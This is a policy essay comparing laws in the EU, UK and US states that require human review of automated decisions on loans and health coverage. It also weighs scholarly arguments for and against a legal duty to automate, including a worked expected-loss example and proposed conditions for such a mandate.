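The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR, took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, announced the same day in its *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) that most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions had started.

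Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA) as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A bank no longer has to show that automating a loan decision is necessary for a contract, or obtain explicit consent. But it must tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks.

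The woman with the car has lost little, because her bank could already automate the refusal under the contract exception and she can still ask for a person to intervene. The change matters more to organisations whose decisions did not fit any of the old exceptions.

The man who was refused a scan keeps more of the old protection. According to Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*, the restriction still applies to significant decisions "based entirely or partly on the processing of special category data". Such data includes information on health, ethnicity and religion. A lender could also be restricted if its model used a customer's payments to a clinic to infer that she was ill.

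The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. On 31 March, the ICO opened a consultation on new guidance.

### American laws on refusing medical care

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but several states have restricted how health insurers use AI. California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. It leaves that judgement to a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues.

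Other states followed with different wording. Since September 2025, Texas has barred AI from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly" and has let the state's insurance commissioner inspect at any time how reviewers use the software. Maryland passed a law similar to California's. Nebraska does not allow AI to be the only basis for a refusal. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement.

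These laws require human review only for refusals. An insurer's software can approve a scan within seconds, but the insurer can't refuse it until a clinician has looked at the patient's file. Medicare's WISeR programme works the same way.

Many Americans fall outside the state laws. About two-thirds of workers with employer health insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law generally prevents states from regulating those plans. Federal rules for these plans guarantee the man a health professional's opinion only if he appeals. That professional cannot be the one consulted on the original refusal or that person's subordinate. A separate federal rule requires Medicare Advantage plans to have a suitably qualified professional review a refusal before they issue it.

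### Colorado's right to a review

Colorado's law covers more kinds of decision, including loans, housing, jobs, insurance and health care. The state passed its first version in 2024 but never put it into effect. A replacement, SB 26-189, became law in May 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

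Colorado's law applies when a system's output has more than a trivial influence on a decision, even if a person makes it. After refusing someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language, according to the Colorado General Assembly. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human review the decision.

California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only if software decides without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody does this, the business generally has to let people opt out of automation or appeal to a person. However, the state's privacy law exempts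 data covered by federal financial-privacy law, so these rights will not help with most ordinary loans.

A business can avoid California's rules by adding a human reviewer, so the regulator has to check whether that person actually reviews the decisions. Colorado's rules still apply when a reviewer is added, as long as the software influences the result. Adding a reviewer can also avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, but not the EU's consumer credit directive, which covers partly automated credit checks too.

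Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in August. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) lists seven factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, including its cost, the harm from the refusal and whether that harm is reversible. If a refusal severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable unless the organisation proves otherwise.

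Lenders worried about the work involved. AFSA (2026), a trade group for consumer lenders, wrote that a proper review operation "cannot responsibly be created in a matter of weeks" and asked for nine to twelve months. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms and banks, wanted the rules to exclude loan servicing and debt collection and not to count a loan as a basic need.

Colorado revised its draft in October and has since adopted final rules. Despite SIFMA's objection, the rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules also set out when a company can decline a request for human review.

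### Federal pressure on the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order named Colorado's 2024 law as an example of excessive regulation. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do that.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 law. The company and the state's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, and the court agreed on 27 April 2026. According to the National Law Review, the replacement law makes many of xAI's claims moot because it drops the duties on algorithmic discrimination that were central to the case. The replacement law keeps the 2024 law's right to a human review.

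### Where each law requires a person

| Law | Refused car loan | Refused scan |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | On request, under the contract or consent exception | Usually on request; the insurer first needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Someone who oversees the system, not necessarily her case | Often no requirement if the insurer is private |
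| UK since February 2026 | On request | On request; automating the refusal needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest |
| Colorado from January 2027 | On request, if commercially reasonable | The same, for insurers the law covers |
| California | Rarely, because of the exemption for financial data | A licensed clinician, before the refusal |
| US employer-funded plan | Not applicable | A health professional, on appeal |

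Only patients in California are sure to have a person consider their case without having to request it. The likely reason is the cost of staff time. Suppose an organisation's software refuses 10,000 people a year and a careful review takes 40 minutes. Reviewing every refusal would take about 6,700 hours a year, which is more than three full-time employees could do. If only 3% of those people asked for a review, the reviews would take 200 hours.

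The saving comes from the 9,700 people who don't ask for a review. Some of them will know the refusal was right, but others will be too ill or too busy to ask, or won't realise they can. Few people appeal against Medicare Advantage refusals, for example, although most appeals succeed. A right to review on request therefore works better for a car loan, which an applicant can seek elsewhere while waiting, than for urgent treatment.

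### Telling a review from a signature

A requirement for human review can fail even when a qualified person signs every decision. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm picked out tests that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process covered cheap, routine tests that patients had already received.

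Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning that people often approve an algorithm's decision because they lack "the time, context or skills" to do anything else. Lawmakers have tried to supply these in different ways. These are the duties of a reviewer under two of the statutes:

| | California, SB 1120 | Colorado, SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" | Someone with training and authority to "approve, modify, or override" |
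| What they must consider | The doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | "Relevant, available primary evidence" |
| When | Before the refusal | After it, on request |

Compliance with California's list is easier to check than whether a reviewer considered the "relevant" evidence. An insurer's records should show whether the reviewer opened a patient's history before refusing a scan, and a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds has plainly not considered each patient's history. The "relevant" standard is more open to dispute, but it suits a law that covers everything from mortgages to school admissions.

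The August draft of Colorado's rules added that, where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. It also barred managers from steering the reviewer or retaliating, and barred the use of the same kind of software to assist with the review. SIFMA argued that competence and authority should matter more than organisational separation. That is a fair point for a small lender with two underwriters, but even a competent reviewer has a reason to agree with the original decision if they answer to the person who made it.

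The draft also covers what kind of review could change the result. In one of its examples, a landlord's software recommends not renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations, but the tenant has evidence that an investigation cleared them. Running the software again would not help because it lacks that evidence, so the reviewer has to consider the evidence directly. If a tenant with a perfect record is refused even though the data are correct, the reviewer should check whether the software is faulty.

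One sentence in the draft could mislead regulators because it treats a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. A careful reviewer of an accurate system will rarely reverse a decision. If regulators judged firms by their reversal rates, firms could comply by approving a few rejected applicants at random.

Records of the review would be better evidence. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill proposes that firms record what the reviewer considered. Together with the time spent on each case, this would expose batch signing, but it would not catch a reviewer who opens every document and then agrees with the software out of habit. To catch that habit, a regulator would have to test reviewers with planted mistakes, which none of these statutes expressly requires.

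Courts have sometimes examined whether a person was really involved in a decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had made the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained how qualified they were. The court therefore treated the dismissals as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The burden of proof was on Uber, which had the records, whereas a driver could hardly have proved what happened inside the company.

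Regulators have found it easier to punish a poor explanation than a sham human review. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for not giving a customer specific reasons after its software rejected his credit card application, although he had a good credit record and a high income. Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 in 2025 for similar failures. An authority can judge an explanation from the company's letter, but it needs access to the company's staff and systems to prove that a review was a sham.

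*Inside Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189*, from Workforce Bulletin, explains that people cannot sue under Colorado's new law, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general alone. The office has said that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and leaves the terms undefined. The promised focus may also exclude the most common failure, in which a reviewer with too many files agrees with nearly every automated decision but intends no harm.

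## Arguments for and against a legal duty to automate

Where software makes fewer mistakes than people, concern for a refused applicant could justify a rule that favours the software rather than a right to human review. In *Automation Rights*, the law professor Orly Lobel (2024) proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty on institutions to use it, where it outperforms people. She would have the law prohibit human intervention in some cases.

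A right to an automated decision would be a smaller step than a duty to automate. The right would let someone applying for a car loan insist that the bank's model assess her, perhaps because she distrusts its underwriter, whereas the duty would require the bank to use the model even if she preferred the underwriter.

### Lobel's six comparisons

Lobel's main complaint is that lawmakers compare AI with perfection rather than with the people it would replace. She suggests six comparisons, which for the car loan would raise these questions:

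| Comparison | Question about the model and the underwriter |
|---|---|
| Performance | Who is more accurate, consistent and quick? |
| Scale and access | How many applicants can each of them serve? |
| Explanation | Who can give the true reasons for a refusal? |
| Tracing failures | Whose records would reveal a run of wrong refusals? |
| Improvement | Who is likely to get better, and how soon? |
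| Liability | Who pays for a mistake? |

Lobel's *The Case for Automation Rights* adds the protection of rights such as equality and privacy as a consideration, but she does not say how to weigh the considerations against each other. If a model makes fewer mistakes but provides no explanation for them, someone still has to decide whether accuracy or explanation matters more.

Lobel blames some of the resistance to AI on bias. People tend to favour the status quo, feel losses more strongly than gains and overrate their own performance. She also thinks lawmakers confuse whether AI is safe with whether it will eliminate jobs. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to require a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Supporters defended it as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. The governor vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill the next year.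 A legislature can reasonably care about truckers' jobs, but if that is its reason for requiring an operator, evidence about crashes will not settle whether the requirement is justified.

### Existing duties to automate

Lobel's main example of a successful duty comes from aviation. At cruising altitudes, airliners may fly 1,000 feet above one another, rather than the previous 2,000, if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot holds the altitude. Lobel presents this as a rule that takes people out of the loop in the riskiest conditions, but the rule is narrower than that. The autopilot has a single task, and instruments can check its performance. The pilots stay at the controls and take over if the equipment fails or turbulence becomes severe, and controllers then put more space between the aircraft.

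Lobel also claims that virtually no laws mandate automation where it has proved safer or more consistent. Her own aviation example counts against this, as do the FHA's scorecard, the liver formula and Kentucky's automatic release of some arrestees. The European Union has required automatic emergency braking in all new cars since 2024, and a 2018 Pennsylvania law requires some old criminal records to be sealed without an application.

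Her argument is stronger for machine learning. Most of these rules require fixed formulas or simple controls, and hardly any make an institution replace its staff with a machine-learning model because the model did better in tests. Recent lawmaking also mostly favors keeping humans involved. The Social Science Research Council describes a surge of human-in-the-loop provisions in American state legislatures.

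The evidence for the additional duties she proposes is uneven. She writes that risk scores in criminal justice reduce racial bias overall, but racial disparities in detention did not change when Kentucky introduced its scores. She also cites a study in which an algorithm helped caseworkers investigate child abuse, which supports giving caseworkers the tool but not taking the decision away from them.

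### From a human decision to a better one

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against the right that Lobel wants to counterbalance. He reasons that people choose the data and goals of every algorithm, so nearly every automated decision already involves a person. The right therefore adds something only if it requires a person to exercise judgement after the algorithm has classified a particular applicant. Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right and rejects each.

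The first argument for a legal duty to automate is accuracy. Huq argues that algorithms usually make fewer mistakes than people, but only for decisions that an agency makes in large numbers and has plenty of past data on, such as those about welfare claims and bail. Algorithms' mistakes may fall unfairly on one group, but human mistakes can too.

The second ground is that people want to take part in the decision and offer their own reasons. Huq replies that a rushed hearing before a powerful stranger can be humiliating, and that an impersonal system may treat a welfare claimant with more dignity. He adds that officials already make many serious decisions, such as police stops in the street, without giving reasons.

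The third objection is that a statistical decision judges someone by what other people did. Huq illustrates this with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably believe that the screen is blue, but a friend who sees it has a better kind of evidence, because her belief would change if the screen did. The difference matters for punishment, because a law deters people only if what happens to them depends on what they do. But Huq points out that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the defendant's, that most government algorithms predict rather than assign blame, and that human officials rely on generalisations too.

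The last objection concerns society as a whole. Automation makes state power easier to use and may concentrate it. Huq shares this worry but doubts that individuals could correct the imbalance by demanding human decisions one at a time. He prefers audits and direct limits on concentrated power.

Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", one that avoids flawed data and meets the industry's ordinary standards. He excludes from this right cases with too little data, cases where nobody can define what the algorithm should predict, and decisions with an ethical component.

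Huq's argument defeats a general veto on automation, but a duty to automate needs further support. He describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. A right to a well-calibrated decision would have entitled Taylor to a better check, but if a duty to automate had removed the official, the mistake might have remained until somebody built that check.

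Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) that if a machine does better in the ways that matter, there is at least an initial case against any right to the worse human alternative. He expects that people may one day demand machine decisions. As an early sign, he cites eBay's automated system for settling disputes, whose users are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute.

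The eBay comparison is weak evidence, because people who trade often are more likely both to have a dispute and to come back. Unlike benefit claimants, who cannot choose another government, they also chose to use eBay. But Coglianese's standard has an advantage over Lobel's proposal, because it does not specify whether a human or an algorithm must decide. An agency could meet it by improving its staff's work, and would have to test and audit an algorithm to show that it was better.

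### The cost of preferring people

If people choose human decisions out of prejudice even when those decisions are worse, leaving the choice to them does harm. Woods's *Robophobia* gathers evidence that they do. In several experiments, patients preferred a human provider even after researchers told them that the provider was less effective than the machine. Huq gives an example from government. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a model that was good at finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices, which had a far lower success rate.

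Woods argues that a preference for humans over algorithms seldom affects only the person who holds it. He imagines Alfred, who takes his child to a human doctor because he likes human doctors, drives himself because he distrusts self-driving cars, and manages a bank's loans by intuition instead of using its algorithm. Alfred's child, other road users and the bank's shareholders share the risks of these choices.

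Woods suggests reversing the default, so that a machine does the job unless someone makes a case for using a person. He would also sometimes ban people from the process, because a machine and a person together can do worse than either alone. Most controversially, he argues that society should sometimes accept a machine that is worse than people if it is likely to improve quickly. Suppose people make 1,000 serious mistakes a year, and a new system would make 1,250 in its first year and 600 a year after that. Over two years, the system would make 1,850 mistakes, compared with 2,000 by people.

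That argument supports a trial better than a mandate. If the system handled only 5% of cases in its first year, it would add about 13 mistakes instead of 250, and the regulator would find out whether it improved as promised. Learning from fewer cases may take longer, but people who had no choice would not be harmed if the forecast proved wrong.

Woods's figures on cars show how hard a fair comparison can be. Tesla reported one accident for every 3.34 million miles driven with its automated features on, compared with one for every 492,000 miles across the United States. But drivers use those features mostly on motorways and in fairly new cars, where accidents are less common anyway. Woods also warns that an algorithm could improve results on average but worsen them for a disadvantaged group, or make people dependent on a powerful company, and that people sometimes trust machines too much.

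### Algorithms and the rule of law

The arguments so far mostly judge a decision by its result. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that how an official reaches it also matters. He considers a proposal to replace appeal judges with AI, leaving aside mercy and democracy to focus on the consistent application of law, an ideal that algorithms seem well suited to. Human judges can fall well short of this ideal. He cites a study of the American asylum system in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although the system assigned cases at random.

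Tasioulas believes that the rule of law respects people's capacity to reason about what to do. People can plan around published rules only if officials decide by those rules. He argues that an AI judge would fail to respect this capacity in three ways.

The first objection is that automated decisions may be hard to explain. A statistical system can reach the legally correct result without applying the law. Tasioulas gives the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. An AI judge could write a fluent legal opinion, but if its stated reasons did not produce the decision, the losing side would not know why it had lost.

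Tasioulas's second concern is answerability. A judge stands behind her decision before the person it affects, whereas the engineers who built an AI judge answer only for the system as a whole. His third is reciprocity, meaning that a trial lets the judge and the parties reason together about what the same law requires. He also worries that if people stop judging cases, they will lose the skill they need to criticise the machines.

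One reply is that much human decision-making offers none of this. A clerk who refuses a benefit claim in two minutes and sends a standard letter has not reasoned with anybody. Tasioulas answers that human judgement at least keeps the possibility open. That is a good reason to keep human judges, but a weaker one to keep human loan officers. His point about explanation also applies mainly to opaque models. The liver formula is public, and the blood tests it lists actually determine a patient's score. A legislature that accepts his argument would therefore have more reason to require a published formula than a model nobody can explain, though even with the formula, no person would answer for each decision. Tasioulas accepts that the benefits may outweigh the losses in some settings and wants to judge each proposal separately.

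### What prediction leaves out

Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024) that poor human decision-making does not mean machines decide better. They argue that machines decide differently from people, and that this difference matters most in decisions about people.

An algorithm needs measurable data. A law school might train one to select students who will pass the bar exam and find well-paid jobs. The algorithm could then reject an applicant who would fail the exam once, pass it later and spend a career representing poor clients, even though training such lawyers is part of the school's purpose.

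Some decisions have no correct answer to predict. A jury can be right or wrong about whether a defendant committed a crime, but the proper length of his sentence depends on what punishment is for. A prediction can also affect the outcome it predicts. If a high risk score leads to a longer sentence, and the extra prison time makes the defendant more likely to reoffend, any later crime will seem to confirm the score.

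Solove and Matsumi see some value in inconsistency, because a prejudice that affects every decision does more harm than one that affects a few. They want high accuracy when a machine lands a plane, but say that other values also matter in credit scoring, school admissions and sentencing.

People, like algorithms, can leave out relevant factors, as when a tired admissions officer looks only at test scores. Algorithms also have the advantage that someone must write down the goal, where critics can see it. Woods therefore argues that an algorithm is the wrong choice if lawmakers do not want to say what they are trying to maximise. By that standard, a mandate is easier to defend for predicting loan defaults than for deciding who deserves cheap credit.

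### Freezing today's technology

A further objection is that a mandate would lock institutions into whatever technology was best when lawmakers wrote it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an essay in a Harvard law journal, warns that the urge to legislate on new technology is often stronger than the justification for it. The essay is mainly about restrictions, but a law that requires a particular system can also hinder the adoption of a better one. Institutions would have less reason to try alternatives, and the supplier would gain a captive market and a reason to lobby to keep the rule.

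Lobel's *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), an earlier and broader version of her argument, lists the assumption that AI is static among the common fallacies of AI policy. She uses this point to argue against restricting AI because of its current faults, but it also applies to requiring AI because of its current strengths.

The best reply is to require a level of performance instead of a product. The aviation rule works roughly this way, since it sets height-keeping standards that different manufacturers' equipment can meet. Such a standard is harder to set for a credit model or a diagnostic tool, because the regulator needs a test that suppliers cannot simply train their systems to pass. Laws that require a human reviewer can also become outdated, so the objection is as much a reason to review those laws as to avoid mandates.

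### Whether people accept automated decisions

Public opinion depends heavily on the kind of decision. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to explain why people prefer AI in some experiments and humans in others. The researchers combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much the task needed a personal approach. People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need personal treatment, as in predicting sales. Otherwise, they preferred a person. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explains both conditions in MIT's *How we really judge AI*.

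Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI (Cohen's *d* = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than one to AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. They found that the aversion varied with the type of decision and with what researchers called the AI, and they argue that it is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

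These findings don't show that the public generally rejects automated decisions. But people can accept an algorithm and still oppose a law that imposes it, and Woods cites evidence from several settings that people do not want governments to mandate robots. Some people also value a human decision for its own sake. Tasioulas quotes a psychologist who found that offenders preferred a human judge even knowing that the judge might make more mistakes. A legislature could respect that preference where the person who holds it bears the consequences, for example by letting a patient opt out of automated screening.

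### Calculating the expected loss

A regulator considering a mandate could estimate the yearly loss from each way of making the decision:

L = N × e × C + A + T + p × D

N is the number of decisions a year, e is the share that are wrong, and C is the average harm from a wrong decision. A is the cost of appeals, and T is one year's share of the cost of changing systems. The last term covers rare, large failures, such as a faulty update that refuses every patient on one drug. In that term, p is the chance of such a failure in a given year, and D is the damage it would do. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals do different amounts of harm, each needs its own e and C. The formula leaves out savings on staff because institutions have a reason to pursue them even without a legal duty.

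In a hypothetical market, ten health insurers each decide 100,000 treatment requests a year. Their reviewers get 6% wrong. Software gets 4% wrong on average, with an error rate of 3% at eight insurers and 8% at the other two, whose patients' records are full of gaps. Each wrong decision does $500 of harm and leads to $50 in appeal costs. Changing systems costs each insurer $200,000 a year. All the insurers buy the software from one supplier, and each year there is a 1% chance that it fails badly and does $30 million of damage at every insurer using it.

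| Yearly loss, in $ millions | Reviewers at all ten | Software at all ten | Software at the eight only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 30.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Appeals | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Transition | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Large failures | 0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| **Total** | **33.0** | **27.0** | **23.8** |

Using software everywhere is $6 million a year better than using reviewers everywhere, but a law requiring it would still be a mistake if the insurers would otherwise choose well. Eight of them would adopt the software anyway, so the law would change only what the other two do. That change would add $3.2 million a year to the total loss, and patients with poor records would bear most of the increase.

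Insurers may not choose well whether to adopt the software, since patients suffer much of the harm from a wrong refusal. Each of the eight reduces the total loss by $1.15 million a year when it adopts the software. A mandate without exceptions would therefore do more good than harm if at least three of the eight would otherwise have kept their reviewers. A mandate that exempted the two insurers with poor records would do better. The most important evidence is about institutions that have not adopted the software, but most studies come from those that have.

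The chance of a large failure is the hardest number to estimate. If it is above 3% a year rather than 1%, using reviewers everywhere is better than using software everywhere. It would take a long time to learn the difference from experience, because even at 4% a year, there is about a two-in-three chance of no large failure in ten years.

The calculation also counts a dollar of harm the same whoever suffers it, and it gives no value to having an official who is accountable for a decision. Lawmakers who care about who is harmed or about accountability have to add those concerns to the calculation or rule out some options beforehand.

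### Conditions for a mandate

These difficulties suggest five conditions for a mandate. The first is that, before a rule binds an institution, the software should have outperformed the institution's staff on the institution's own cases, with separate results for the groups most likely to be harmed. The comparison should test the arrangement the law would require, because a study of software working alone cannot justify a rule that has staff work with it, or the reverse.

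The second condition is a way to get an exception when the software lacks an important fact. Someone with no stake in the result should decide these cases, as the national review board does for liver patients. The mandate will have little effect if exceptions are too easy to get, as happened with Kentucky's judges, but people like Catherine Taylor will have no remedy if exceptions are too hard to get.

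Third, a monitor independent of both the institution and the supplier should review the results and have the power to suspend the system. It should check a sample of all decisions, not only those that people appeal, and publish its findings so that outsiders can question the rule itself.

The fourth is an expiry date, so that the duty lapses after a few years unless the regulator shows, with new evidence, that it still helps. This addresses much of the worry that the duty would freeze technology, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the rule. Both benefits are lost if the regulator extends the date automatically.

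Lastly, people must still be able to take over from the software. One way to ensure this is to have staff decide a small random share of cases without it. If one of the eight insurers in the example did this for 2% of its requests, its staff would decide 2,000 cases a year and make about 60 more mistakes than the software. This would cost $33,000 a year in harm and appeals, but the insurer would keep some trained reviewers and could keep comparing their decisions with the software's. Even this may be too little practice for difficult work, so the insurer would have to test whether its staff could take over.

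A mandate that fails one of these conditions might still do some good, but a regulator can usually get much of the same benefit through milder measures, such as paying for the software or giving patients a right to ask for it.

### Three decisions

Money-laundering alerts are in some ways a good candidate for a mandate. The task involves huge numbers of transactions and needs little personal treatment, and the public gains more from catching launderers than a bank does, so some banks may invest too little. But because banks rarely learn which launderers they missed, supervisors would have to help them measure error rates, perhaps by adding invented launderers to test data. Criminals also adapt, and if every bank had to use the same model, a gang that learned to evade it could launder money through any of them. At present, a supervisor could at most justify requiring banks to consult a tested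 system of their choice, and should not require them to close alerts because the software ranks them low.

A duty to automate prescription renewals would fail the first condition, because Utah's pilot has not compared the software's rate of harmful mistakes with that of ordinary clinics. A trial could randomly assign willing patients to the software or a clinic, then count missed doses and hospital visits. If the software did well, a right to use it would make more sense than a duty, because a right would let patients who wanted the software benefit from it without forcing it on the rest.

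Decisions on whether to cover treatment call for separate rules for approvals and refusals, since wrong refusals harm patients more than wrong approvals. A law could require insurers to approve a request automatically when it plainly meets published criteria, and leave every refusal to a clinician. Insurers could audit a sample of the approvals and pause automatic approval if fraud rose. A duty to follow the software's refusals would be much harder to justify. Medicare's WISeR programme has not yet shown that the treatment it prevented was unnecessary, and patients' files often leave out facts about their circumstances.
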